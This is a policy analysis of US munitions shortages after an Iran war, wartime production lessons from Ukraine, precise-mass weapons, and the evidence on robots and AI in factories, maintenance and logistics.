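American officials rejected such reports for months. In April the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, responded to CSIS that the military could meet its current tasks and keep fighting Iran if the ceasefire collapsed, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Missile Stocks Drained by Iran War*. In July Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations, told NBC News that the forces had everything they needed for the campaign and that whoever was leaking claims to the contrary belonged in jail. The Pentagon had not confirmed any of the CSIS figures by the end of July, according to Army Times (2026).

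Parnell and Waltz were talking about the war with Iran, and Cancian and Park agree with them about it. In April and again in November, Cancian and Park concluded that the United States had enough missiles to keep fighting Iran. They are concerned about a war with China, for which they judged the stocks too small even before February.

Trump went further and asserted that stocks were full, but in September the Defense Department's inspector general told Congress that the war had caused a shortfall. The inspector general's report put the cost of munitions used by 30 June at $22.3 billion, two thirds of the whole cost of the war, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already said that rebuilding stocks would take "months and years", depending on the weapon. The war worsened a shortage that the army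 already knew about. General Randy George, the army chief of staff whom Hegseth removed, had warned before the war that the shortage of missile defence munitions would last into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*.

### Old orders and new contracts

After Congress funds new missiles, the Pentagon takes some months to sign a contract. The manufacturer then takes two to three years to deliver the first missile and up to another year to deliver the rest of the batch. For JASSM air-launched cruise missiles in the 2027 budget, CSIS expects these steps to take 6, 36 and 11 months, more than four years in all. Most missiles that arrive during a war were therefore ordered well before it.

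American forces fired similar numbers of JASSMs and Tomahawks in the first phase, about 1,100 and a little over 1,000 respectively. The Air Force had bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, and the factory was already running at its surge rate, so the May projection showed the stock recovering within about a year. Tomahawk purchases had averaged 86 a year, and the factory was making fewer than 200 a year because it had few orders. The Tomahawk stock will take until late 2030 to recover.

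The United States had bought about 225 Patriot missiles a year over the previous decade, and it now receives about half of the 650 produced annually. At 325 a year, replacing the 1,245 fired in the first phase would take 3.8 years, close to the 3.5 years that Cancian and Park first estimated.

Since January 2026 the Pentagon has tried to increase munitions production through framework agreements, in which it signals several years of future purchases and manufacturers pay to expand their plants. CSIS's *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* lists the capacity targets, and CSIS's August study of the munitions industry gives the budget requests and contracts.

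| Weapon | Recent output a year | Planned capacity a year | Requested for 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Contract announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 MSE | About 600 | 2,000 | 341 | 3,203 | Up to $58.6 billion |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 | 37 | 857 | Up to $35 billion |
| Tomahawk | Under 200 | Over 1,000 | 57 | 1,049 | $22.9 billion |

The jump in requests shows how little the Pentagon had been asking for. The manufacturers appear to believe the new figures, since the publicly traded companies that signed agreements spent 31 percent more on plant and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. But Congress must still fund the framework agreements, and 92 percent of the PAC-3 interceptors in the 2027 request depend on a separate spending bill that may not pass.

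### Four weapons after the invasion of Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tested the American arms industry earlier, and enough time has passed to compare results. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, asked why production of some weapons rose sharply between 2022 and 2024 and production of others did not. The Pentagon had published a list of large increases and implied that its wartime spending had produced them. Because a list of only successes cannot test that claim, Loidolt also included weapons whose output had stalled.

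One study compared US Army records of purchases and production rates from 2002 to 2024 with the programme histories of four guided weapons: the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile; the Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile; GMLRS, a guided rocket with a range of about 70 kilometres; and the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system. The army manages all four, and the United States had given them to Ukraine before 2024. Officials or manufacturers had said they wanted to produce each of them faster.

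Stinger production did worst. The army had not bought a Stinger for 18 years. In 2022 it placed an order within 20 days of receiving the money, but parts of the missile's seeker were no longer on sale and engineers had to redesign them. Assembling the missile takes handwork, and most of the people who knew how to do it had retired. The manufacturer and the Pentagon did not expect the missiles ordered in May 2022 before mid-2026.

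Javelin output rose by 14 percent. Before the war, the production line needed both American and foreign orders to reach the minimum rate that keeps it running. When orders surged, its rocket motor supplier fell behind, and the line was short of workers, tools and test equipment.

The other two had busy production lines when the war began. The army and foreign buyers ordered more than 26,000 GMLRS rockets between 2017 and 2021, and in that period the managers bought a lifetime's supply of a critical chip and began adding a second motor supplier. GMLRS output rose by 40 percent, to 14,000 a year. (Loidolt's article gives 14,000 as a monthly figure, but it must be annual, since orders over the five years totaled about 26,000.) The Pentagon reported that PAC-3 MSE output more than doubled. The army had bought over 1,000 of these interceptors from 2015 to 2021, and Lockheed expanded its plant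 between 2019 and late 2022.

Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis, and the investment that came with them, explain which weapons surged in production. The Pentagon found the money and signed contracts quickly for all four weapons, so slow contracting cannot explain why production of two of them lagged.

He acknowledges that four cases, not picked at random, cannot settle the question. The weapons differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. GMLRS and the PAC-3 MSE are newer, and the army wanted more of them. It planned to replace the Stinger, so it had stopped buying the missile and the parts had gone out of date. The study period is also short. The PAC-3 plant expansion took about three years, so a new building paid for in 2022 would hardly have affected output by 2024. His study is strong evidence that emergency money raises output little in the first two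 years, but weak evidence about its effect by the fifth. The short-term finding fits the longer record. After a 1982 exercise, American military planners concluded that a six-month surge would barely raise production, because components arrived slowly, there was too little specialised equipment and only one company made certain parts.

### Shells and drones

Artillery shells are far simpler than guided missiles, but Western production of them still took years to grow. When Russia invaded, the US Army was making about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month. It reached about 40,000 a month in 2024 and missed its goal of making 100,000 a month by October 2025. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and it delivered about half on time.

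Russia did better, largely by adding people and hours to factories it already had. NATO officials estimated in early 2024 that it was making about 250,000 artillery munitions a month, or three million a year. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London put new production in the two main calibres at about 2.1 million for 2024. Russia had kept large Soviet plants and old stocks that it could refurbish. NATO officials said its factories were running day and night on 12-hour shifts, and estimated that the defence workforce had grown from between 2 and 2.5 million before the war to about 3.5 million.

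Drone production grew faster than production of any other weapon in the war. Vladimir Putin said Russia made about 140,000 drones in 2023 and more than 1.5 million in 2024. Ukraine's defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million in 2024, nearly all from Ukrainian makers, and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, and their totals mix tiny drones with much larger ones. Even if the true numbers were half as large, they would still be far above the few thousand drones either side had in early 2022.

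Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a target. A workshop can make them with soldering irons, 3D printers and people who learn the job quickly. It buys the motors, cameras, batteries and circuit boards, then assembles and tests the drones. Output grows when workshops add benches and staff or new workshops open. Ukraine has hundreds of drone makers, so a Russian strike on one of them has little effect on national output, and small firms can change a design within weeks when Russian jamming defeats it. FPV drones don't require the propellant buildings or seeker lines that limit PAC-3 production.

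Russia organised production of its larger drones differently, building a big plant at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, to make its own version of the Shahed-136, an Iranian attack drone that can fly more than a thousand kilometres. Managers staffed the lines partly with teenage students from a local technical college and young women recruited from African countries, which suggests that the work needs little training and that Russia was short of workers.

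Both countries depend heavily on Chinese parts. In March 2025 the Ukrainian firm Vyriy handed over what it described as its first 1,000 FPV drones without any, which suggests such drones were still rare after three years of war. Money also limited Ukraine's production. Ukrainian officials repeatedly said that the country's arms makers could build much more than the government could afford to order, although CSIS puts Ukrainian military spending in 2025 at 39.6 percent of GDP.

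### The case for precise mass

If a Tomahawk takes four years to replace, a state could instead buy weapons that are faster to make. *Out of Ammo* (Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues, 2026), published by the Council on Foreign Relations in August, makes this case for the defence of Taiwan. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has written widely on drones, co-wrote it. China's leaders want to be able to take the island by 2027, and the report argues that spending more on Patriots and Tomahawks will not deliver enough of them within two years, because the factories lack materials, workers and time. Cheap drones and missiles can use parts from commercial suppliers, and several companies can build the same design, as shipyards did with the Liberty ship. Ukraine has shown that such production can grow by orders of magnitude. *Out of Ammo* therefore recommends that the Pentagon order large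 numbers of these weapons immediately, put delivery dates ahead of cost and quality, and keep buying the expensive weapons as well.

The Pentagon has started on much of this. The table lists its main plans, based on CSIS and Doshi et al., with the JASSM for comparison.

| Weapon | Planned number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range drones (Drone Dominance) | 300,000–340,000 by the end of 2027 | $2,300 (goal) |
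| LUCAS, a copy of the Shahed-136 | n/a | $35,000–55,000 |
| Air-launched cruise missile (FAMM) | About 27,000 over five years | $218,000 |
| Hypersonic cruise missile (MACE) | About 4,500 by 2031 | $300,000 (goal) |
| Ground-launched cruise missile (LCCM) | 10,000 by the start of 2030 | n/a |
| JASSM | Nearly 500 a year recently | $2.6 million |

The 27,000 FAMM missiles would cost about $5.9 billion, and the same money would buy fewer than 2,300 JASSMs. Missiles, interceptors and guided bombs costing under $600,000 each made up about half of the units in the Pentagon's 2027 request, and the Pentagon expects their share to be more than 70 percent in 2031.

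Most of these weapons exist only as prototypes or small batches, so their prices are partly targets. Estimates for LUCAS, which American forces have already fired at Iran, range from $35,000 to $55,000. In August, Doshi and colleagues found that the Pentagon still had over 90 percent of the precise-mass money Congress approved in 2025 left to spend.

A more basic objection is that cheap weapons tend to have short ranges, so something expensive has to carry them close to the target. A bomb with a JDAM guidance kit costs under $100,000 and delivers the same 1,000 pounds as a JASSM, just as accurately. But an aircraft must fly near the target to drop it, and American aircraft could do that over Iran only after destroying much of its air defence. China's air defences would take much longer to wear down. CSIS warns that American forces may have to fall back on weapons with ranges under 300 miles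 (Fletcher 2026, *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*). FPV drones, with a range of about 20 miles, would be of little use across the Taiwan Strait.

LUCAS might answer the objection, but its published specifications differ. CSIS gives it a range of about 500 miles and a 40-pound warhead, while Doshi and colleagues give it a range of 2,000 kilometres (about 1,240 miles) and a payload of 50 to 150 kilograms. If the CSIS figures are right, LUCAS launchers would have to sit well within reach of Chinese missiles, and each drone would do little damage to a large ship. Doshi and colleagues concede that the low-cost munitions the United States already has in quantity need launchers that can survive, and that a Pacific war would require some weapons different from those used in Ukraine. Putting ground-launched cruise missiles in shipping containers would spread the launchers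 out, but forces would still have to land them on islands and keep them supplied.

Cheap interceptors can stop drones but not yet ballistic missiles. The US Army has bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones at under $10,000 each to defend against drones. American forces rarely fired Patriots at drones, although commentators often compare the price of a $4 million Patriot with that of a $50,000 Shahed. Their problem was ballistic missiles. The Missile Defense Agency wants an interceptor for these at under $750,000, and Lockheed is developing one that would cost less than half as much as a PAC-3 MSE.

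Adversaries of the United States can also use precise mass. Iran and Russia fired cheap drones in salvos that the United States could not match with its own. If both sides can build such drones by the hundred thousand, having more parts and money will help more than having a better missile.

### Where labour was the limit

Labour clearly limited output where the product was simple and the plant or parts were already available. Russian shell factories raised production by adding shifts, and Ukrainian workshops did so by adding workbenches. Robots or AI-guided assembly could help most here, and would be valuable to a country short of both soldiers and workers. Drone makers would still need to obtain motors and batteries, and Ukraine would still have to pay for the drones.

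Too few orders limited Tomahawk production, so a more automated factory would have stood idle for longer. Once large orders arrived for PAC-3 and THAAD, plant and supplier capacity limited production. The THAAD line already runs at its surge rate of 96 interceptors a year and needs new buildings and tools to exceed it. A shortage of motors was the first limit on Javelin production. Engineers had to redesign the Stinger to replace parts that were no longer sold. AI that speeds up engineering work might have shortened that redesign, though the new parts would still have had to pass tests.

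Skilled labour mattered for missile production in a way that worker numbers don't show. When orders stop, manufacturers lay off workers and lose their skills, as happened at the Stinger plant. A production line that depends less on skilled workers might be easier to leave idle and restart, which would make it cheaper to keep spare capacity between wars. Neither war has tested this idea, and reducing the need for skilled workers may not be enough, since the Stinger's parts had also gone out of production.

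## What automation has done in factories

Besides making idle production lines easier to restart, automation might let the same workforce make more weapons. Economists have measured how much programmed robots, and later AI, raise output in civilian factories. They found gains in some cases, but these were much smaller than the increases a long war demands. New weapons plants allow a more direct comparison, but there are few of them, and the most heavily promoted one had not made a usable shell by the summer of 2026.

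### Programmed robots in civilian industry

*Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), the best-known estimate of how industrial robots affect productivity, covers 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Because thriving industries may buy more robots, Graetz and Michaels used the fact that robots suit some tasks much better than others, which gave some industries more reason to buy them regardless of how well they were doing. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour worked, and that without robots output per hour would have been about 5 percent lower.

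Later work points to a smaller effect. Schneider (2024), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, collected 1,813 estimates from 81 studies and found strong signs that positive results are more likely to be published than disappointing ones. After he corrected for this, robots seemed to have raised productivity marginally at best. Gains were weakest at low levels of robot use, probably because reorganising a factory is costly, and shrank again at high levels. Schneider works for VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, so his result goes against his employer's commercial interest.

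Industry averages hide what happens inside a firm that buys robots. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses a survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers a year from 1990 to 2016 to compare firms that bought robots with firms that looked about as likely to buy them but did not. Within four years, robots had raised a firm's output by 20 to 25 percent and its employment by about 10 percent. Labour costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points as a share of output value.

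Some of that extra output came at the expense of competitors. Koch and colleagues estimate that when robot users make half of an industry's sales, the other firms lose 10 percent of their jobs and an even larger share of their output. A state at war gains nothing when one factory takes business from another, so the national gain must be smaller than the firm's gain. Even a 25 percent gain in four years would be small compared with Lockheed's plan to more than triple PAC-3 MSE output in about the same time.

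### AI and an early fall in productivity

The best data on AI in manufacturing come from US Census Bureau surveys. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8 percent of about 28,500 American plants used any AI in 2021. One typical use is using cameras to inspect finished products for defects.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity than similar plants. The comparison adjusts for size, industry, equipment, management and other software.

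A second method gave a productivity loss of about 44 percent. It compares plants by whether their managers, when asked what held back the use of AI, mentioned a lack of AI expertise. Plants where managers did not mention it used somewhat more AI, and the researchers assume that this expertise affects productivity only through AI. The two groups differed little in how much AI they used, so the method would magnify even a small error in that assumption. McElheran and colleagues apply the figure only to plants whose use of AI depended on having such expertise. The evidence for an early loss is fairly good, but 44 percent is a poor guide to its usual size.

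Changes inside the plants help explain the loss. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was linked to abandoning management routines that had worked well. Plants that got through this period later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, those that used AI more heavily raised their output per worker by about 2 percent more between 2017 and 2021.

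Economists call this pattern a J-curve, a dip followed by a longer rise. The surveys do not show when the dip ends, and the later gains exclude plants that closed. The surveys also predate the generative AI tools and AI-controlled robots of the past few years, which may be easier to introduce. If the pattern still holds, a government that first brought AI into its arms factories after a war began could lose output in the early months, just as its stocks were running down. American munitions plants may be especially exposed to this loss. Most of them date from the Second World War and work much as they did then, according to *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* (Chambers, 2025).

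### Robots with AI control

Programmed robots are poor at handling parts that bend or arrive in random positions, so people still do some steps on otherwise automated lines. A robot can do some of these steps if a neural network adjusts its movements using camera images. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, who work for the robot maker Neuromeka, tested one of the company's robots on an electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea (*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, 2026). The robot picked up each motor, pushed three flexible cables through holes with less than a millimetre to spare, and soldered them. The engineers trained it on less than 20 minutes of examples per task and kept ordinary programmed motions for the steps that never vary.

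In 5 hours and 10 minutes the robot completed 108 motors and soldered 322 of 324 cables correctly. It took 159 seconds per motor when uninterrupted, compared with 141 for experienced workers, but it needed no breaks. The bigger gain came from freeing the worker to do other steps while the robot soldered. Previously, one person ran a dipping machine, soldered the cables and tested the motor in turn, which took 319 seconds per motor. The robot finished a motor every 172 seconds, including pauses, so if the worker can keep up with the dipping and testing, the same person can turn out about 85 percent more motors.

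Two errors in 324 is a good result for a motor line, but errors add up in a more complex product. If a weapon needed 100 such operations, each with the same error rate, only about 54% of weapons would have no faults.

A trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, went worse. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) adapted a general-purpose model that converts camera images and instructions directly into arm movements, as described in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*. The robot had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid would close flat. After about 10 hours of demonstrations, its success rate fell short of the team's expectations. The published error percentages are consistent with 13 failures in each of the two hardest trials, which used about 30 bags each, for a success rate a little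 under 60 percent. In 65 percent of the failures, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. In 23 percent, the robot picked up several bags at once.

Part of the difference may be that the Siemens team used one model for the whole task, while Neuromeka's engineers used AI only where programmed motions fail. Robots also struggle with precision. In simulations, the best robot in *FurnitureVLA* (2026) assembled furniture correctly 80 percent of the time, with magnets helping to pull the parts together. When the researchers cut the permitted misalignment to a quarter of its original value, success fell to 18 percent.

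Companies have kept robots working for longer on simpler jobs. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, two humanoid robots spent 11 months loading metal parts into a machine where a conventional robot welded them, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, published by the robots' maker, Figure, reports that they loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about three per car. The companies aimed to place more than 99 percent of parts correctly in each shift without human help. The forearm electronics overheated and needed a redesign, according to heise's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*. Early in the project, Fortune (2025) found that one robot had been practising outside production hours while Figure's chief executive spoke of a "fleet" at work.

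Chinese manufacturers are running similar trials. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a report by the state news agency, describes a trial at an electronics plant in which a robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker. On a line for seat-belt parts, the same model of robot cut the time to tap a hole from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. The garment-robot company Aitu told Xinhua that its machines could do single steps well but could not run a whole process without people. Its chief executive put the robot's efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a worker's in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

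These robots could help most at stations where manual work limits output, as in Stinger assembly. Most of the figures come from the companies that sell the robots, and several cover only a single shift.

### Shell plants in Texas and Iowa

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Army paid for a new factory in Mesquite, near Dallas, to make the steel bodies of 155-millimetre shells. When it opened in May 2024, army leaders presented it as an example of their effort to modernise an industrial base left over from the Second World War (U.S. Army, *Army inaugurates Universal Artillery Projectile Lines facility*, 2024). They promised a highly automated plant that could switch quickly between calibres. Its three lines were to make 30,000 shell bodies a month. By March 2026 it had made none that met the army's specifications, according to an inspector general's report quoted in *New $500M Artillery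 Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026).

ProPublica reconstructed what went wrong from interviews with 36 current and former employees of the government and General Dynamics, which runs the plant. Traditional shell plants shape very hot steel in forging presses. General Dynamics bought lines from Repkon, a Turkish company, that add a step in which a spinning machine squeezes and stretches the steel, much as a potter shapes clay. Repkon had designed the lines for an older shell made of a different steel. Nobody had shown that they could make the newer shell, but the army ordered three because they were available sooner than traditional machines.

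The stretching machine often cracked the steel, and workers hit the presses with sledgehammers to keep them working. Robot arms soaked in oil caught fire while moving hot steel, and some swung into other machines. General Dynamics told ProPublica that its reporting "fundamentally mischaracterizes the circumstances", but did not list any errors. The army says the failure cost taxpayers $533 million.

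The robots added to the problems, but the main risk was an unproven way of shaping metal. General Dynamics is now replacing most of the Repkon equipment with traditional machines like those in its century-old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania. It has also brought in Deterrence, a three-year-old company that promises AI-run manufacturing and has never held a Pentagon contract. The army expects 20,000 shells a month from Mesquite in 2027, a third fewer than originally planned.

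The army did better with its other plants. Expansion and modernisation had brought total output to 36,000 shells a month by March 2026, a little below the figure reported for 2024. Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026) reports that the supply of shell bodies limits further increases. Without Mesquite, the army expects enough bodies for 71,000 shells a month, while the plants that fill shells with explosive should be able to fill 140,000 by December 2027. If Mesquite delivers its 20,000, the supply of bodies will rise to 91,000 a month, still short of the army's target of 100,000 shells.

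The army's other large automated project is a filling plant, so it would not relieve that shortage. In August 2025 the army gave MSM Group North America, part of a Czech arms company, a $635 million contract to build the Future Artillery Complex in Iowa. The plant could fill more than 36,000 shells a month and will probably take four years to build (Demarest 2025, *Army kickstarts plans for huge artillery ammo factory in Iowa*). Robots are to do much of the handling and improve the pouring of explosive. The army also promises that the plant will switch between products with little lost time and run economically at low output. If it does, the army could keep spare capacity in peacetime more cheaply. As at Mesquite, the army awarded the contract without competition and before settling its final terms.

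### Anduril's line without robots

Anduril, an American company known for autonomous weapons, has almost no robots on the line for the Fury, a jet-powered combat drone it builds at its Arsenal-1 plant near Columbus, Ohio. John Malone, who heads production of the company's uncrewed aircraft, used to work at Tesla. He told reporters that Tesla's attempt to automate everything on the Model 3 "really threatened the ramp" and that Tesla ended up building cars in a tent, according to Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026). Anduril plans to build by hand first and then automate the steps where robots would help, such as painting.

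Anduril has put more effort into making its Fury aircraft easy to build. Its engineers chose aluminium over titanium and avoided large castings and forgings, which few suppliers can make. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, 94 percent of the Fury's components are commercially available. These choices address the supply problems that delayed missile production during the war in Ukraine.

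Anduril's Fury assembly line at Arsenal-1 has 22 workstations. With one shift, an aircraft moves to the next station every five working days, which gives about 50 aircraft a year. Anduril expects up to 150 with three shifts. Work began in March 2026, three months early, and the first aircraft came out on 27 July, according to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*. The main hangar was still unfinished that day, according to WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026). About 30 workers started the line. If they could sustain 50 aircraft a year, each Fury would take about 0.6 worker-years to assemble, not counting the labour in its parts.

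Anduril's Arsenal-1 site had more than 300 employees by October, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026), and the company expects about 4,000 by 2035. Anduril says it will make 15 times as many units across all its products in 2026 as in 2025. Janes notes that this figure includes new products, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the company can make any one of them.

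The table sets what each plant's backers promised beside what it had delivered.

| Plant | Product | Promised output | Delivered | Start | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas | 155 mm shell bodies | 30,000 a month | No usable ones by March 2026 | Opened May 2024 | Most laid off or on furlough |
| Future Artillery Complex, Iowa | Filled 155 mm shells | Over 36,000 a month | n/a | About 2029 | n/a |
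| Arsenal-1, Ohio | Fury drones | 50 a year, later 150 | First aircraft in July 2026 | March 2026 | About 30 on the line at first |

Anduril's aircraft and the army's shells are too different to compare in numbers. But Anduril's plant, which started with less automation, began producing within months, and its managers can still add robots later. The army committed its Mesquite plant to new machinery before anyone had made an acceptable shell with it.

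### Factories that can switch designs

A factory built for one weapon is of little use when the government stops ordering that weapon or needs another. In *Building an Arsenal That Survives the Tenth Salvo* (2026), Kevin Czinger, founder of the manufacturing company Divergent, proposes a network of factories that do not depend on a particular design, spread over many sites and run by software. Each site would hold digital designs for the bodies and frames of many weapons and could make whichever the forces needed most. If an enemy destroyed one site, others could take over its work.

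Approval of parts is the main obstacle. At present, certification depends on the particular factory and process, so moving production means qualifying the part again. Czinger wants the certification to travel with the digital design. He also asks the government to do four other things:

- merge its separate catalogues of weapon structures
- adopt a common strategy for components
- give companies credit in competitions for industrial capacity
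- admit factories in allied countries to the network

The government would own the technical standard, so that no company could become the only supplier.

Czinger acknowledges that his company already runs such factories and would profit from much of what he recommends, especially government spending on the network. His best example is a fuel nozzle tip that GE prints from metal powder on dozens of machines in one plant, which shows that many machines can make the same approved part in volume. Making many different parts at several companies' sites during a war would be much harder.

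The proposal covers weapon structures, which were not the main limit on the missiles in short supply. Printing more airframes would not produce more PAC-3 seekers or Javelin rocket motors. Czinger himself quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, telling the Senate, "You can't AI your way out of material deficiency." Scattered sites also need working transport between them, and Mitsubishi's network of small suppliers collapsed under bombing in 1945. Flexible factories would be most useful for cheap missiles and drones, whose designs change often and whose other parts are easier to buy.

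Few independent figures exist for the companies already working this way, and most public claims about their speed and cost come from the companies themselves. Divergent prints metal structures and joins them with robots, and Hadrian, another American company, uses software to plan and run much of the machining in its factories. Even less is public about automated weapons plants in China and Europe. The Chinese trials described by Xinhua and the Siemens trial in Germany took place in civilian factories, so they provide no evidence about missile or shell output.

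Anduril has announced a second plant, still only planned, to make parts for Virginia-class submarines. The company calls it a "software-defined shipyard". Seapower Magazine's *Anduril, U.S. Navy Invest $6.6B to Expand America's Submarine Industrial Base* (2026) puts Anduril's own investment at $3.7 billion.

### What cheaper assembly labour buys

Savings on assembly labour matter less when that labour is a small part of a weapon's cost. If assembly labour is a share s of the cost, and automation removes a fraction r of that labour, the cost of each weapon falls by a fraction s × r. A fixed budget then buys 1 / (1 − s × r) times as many weapons.

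Suppose a hypothetical missile costs $4 million, of which 5 percent, or $200,000, is assembly labour. Robots that halve the labour cost would bring the missile down to $3.9 million, so a $4 billion budget would buy 1,025 missiles instead of 1,000. Removing all the assembly labour would raise that only to 1,052. The table shows the effect of halving labour costs at other hypothetical labour shares.

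| What automation halves | Labour's share of cost | Fall in unit cost | Extra weapons for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final assembly of a missile | 5% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Assembly of a simple drone | 30% | 15% | 18% |
| All work on a missile, including suppliers' | 60% | 30% | 43% |

The last row is larger because the price of every purchased part includes the wages of workers further down the supply chain. Robots in the final plant don't reduce that labour. Automating mines, chip plants and machine shops as well could cut costs far more. This is consistent with Harrison's explanation of why rich countries mobilized well in the world wars, which rests on productivity across the whole economy.

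These savings also have to repay the cost of the machines. If the robots for the missile line cost $50 million, the company must build 500 missiles to recover that money. At the 86 Tomahawks a year that the Pentagon was buying, that would take nearly six years.

A factory's output depends on its slowest stage. Suppose a factory can assemble only 500 missiles a year because it cannot find more workers, while its suppliers can deliver 700 seekers and 900 motors. If robots halve the assembly work, the same staff can assemble 1,000 missiles, but the factory finishes only 700 because it runs out of seekers. Output rises by 40 percent, although the cost of a missile barely changes. Labour's share of the cost is therefore a poor guide to how many more weapons automation can add.

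### Extra shifts and automated plants

A factory that works by hand on one shift can raise output by adding shifts, provided it can find workers and parts. Anduril expects to triple Fury production by adding two shifts, and Russian shell plants raised output by working around the clock. An automated factory may have less room to do this. Robots earn back their cost fastest when they run most of the day, so a company that automates has a reason to build a smaller line and keep it busy. In a war, that line has few idle hours left, and raising output means buying more machines.

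A government could pay for a large automated plant and leave much of it idle in peacetime, with less risk of losing skills than at the Stinger plant. But the robots would still need spare parts, maintenance and people who understand them, and the suppliers would need idle capacity too. The Iowa complex may eventually provide evidence about the cost, because the army wants it to run economically at both high and low rates.

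No study has covered an attempt to surge production at a fully automated plant during a war. The Spanish and American studies cover firms that chose when to adopt new technology in peacetime, mostly with normal supplies and years to adjust. The robot trials followed single stations. Mesquite was a wartime rush project, but the army combined new machines, a new process and a hurried contract, so Mesquite's failure can't be blamed on automation alone.

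The military could learn more by paying an automated plant to run at its highest rate for three months in peacetime, with its suppliers trying to keep pace, and recording what ran short first. The results would show whether robots had changed the limits that American planners identified in their 1982 exercise.

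## AI in supply, repair and transport

A force can last longer without new weapons if more of its existing ones work and are in the right place. In the endurance formula, better supply and repair can raise both the usable stock, S, and the number of weapons that reach the forces, p. A state gets no use from an aircraft waiting for a part, an interceptor on the wrong continent or a cargo lost at sea. Militaries are trying to reduce this waste with AI and with simpler software that is often called AI.

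### Ten more aircraft from the same fleet

Suppose an air force has 100 aircraft, of which 55 can fly on a given day. If better maintenance raises that to 65, it gains ten usable aircraft. To gain ten by buying aircraft instead, it would need about 18 (10 / 0.55), because at the old rate only 55 percent of the new ones could fly on a given day.

Faster repair is one way to keep more aircraft available. The average number under repair equals the number that break down each day multiplied by the days each one stays out of service. If 1.5 aircraft break down a day and each is out of service for 30 days, an average of 45 are under repair. Cutting that time to about 23 days reduces the average to about 35. Part of the time is usually spent waiting for a spare, so getting spares sooner could shorten it even if mechanics work no faster.

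The gain also lets the air force fight for longer. If the enemy destroys two aircraft a day, no replacements arrive and the air force needs at least 40 that can fly, it can hold out for 19 days at the new rate instead of 14 at the old one. But this is a one-time improvement. Even perfect availability would be equivalent to only 82 extra aircraft at the old rate, while a factory can keep adding aircraft every month. Extra flying also uses up fuel, crews and parts faster, and exposes more aircraft to the enemy.

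### Predicting failures

Mechanics traditionally replace a part on a fixed schedule or after it breaks. In predictive maintenance, sensors record signs of wear such as heat and vibration, software compares the readings with records of earlier failures, and mechanics replace the part when the software predicts a failure. This requires sensors on the equipment and accurate repair records. A false alarm wastes a good part, and a missed failure can leave an aircraft stranded.

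The Pentagon issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 and in 2007 told the services to begin using it. Yet the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the services still did not regularly replace parts on the basis of forecasts. They were spending nearly $90 billion a year on maintenance. Army and Navy officials gave examples in which forecasts might have prevented accidents on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 jets, but acknowledged that these came from limited experience. The services generally had no measures for judging the results.

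GAO made 16 recommendations on predictive maintenance, and by January 2026 the services had carried out nine. The Navy has done best. It now tracks maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures, and reports its results every year. The Army expects its first full predictive maintenance programmes in 2027. Six of the seven open recommendations concern measuring or monitoring results, so after more than twenty years nobody can say how many percentage points of availability predictive maintenance has added across the American forces. A rise in availability from 55 to 65 percent is therefore still only an illustration.

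The obstacles to using forecasts of part failures were largely organisational. Units could not order a replacement until a part broke, so even a correct forecast did not get them a spare in advance. The services have started to change that rule. They have also begun to let mechanics spend the hours they save on other overdue repairs, which removes one reason to ignore the forecasts.

### Placing spare parts

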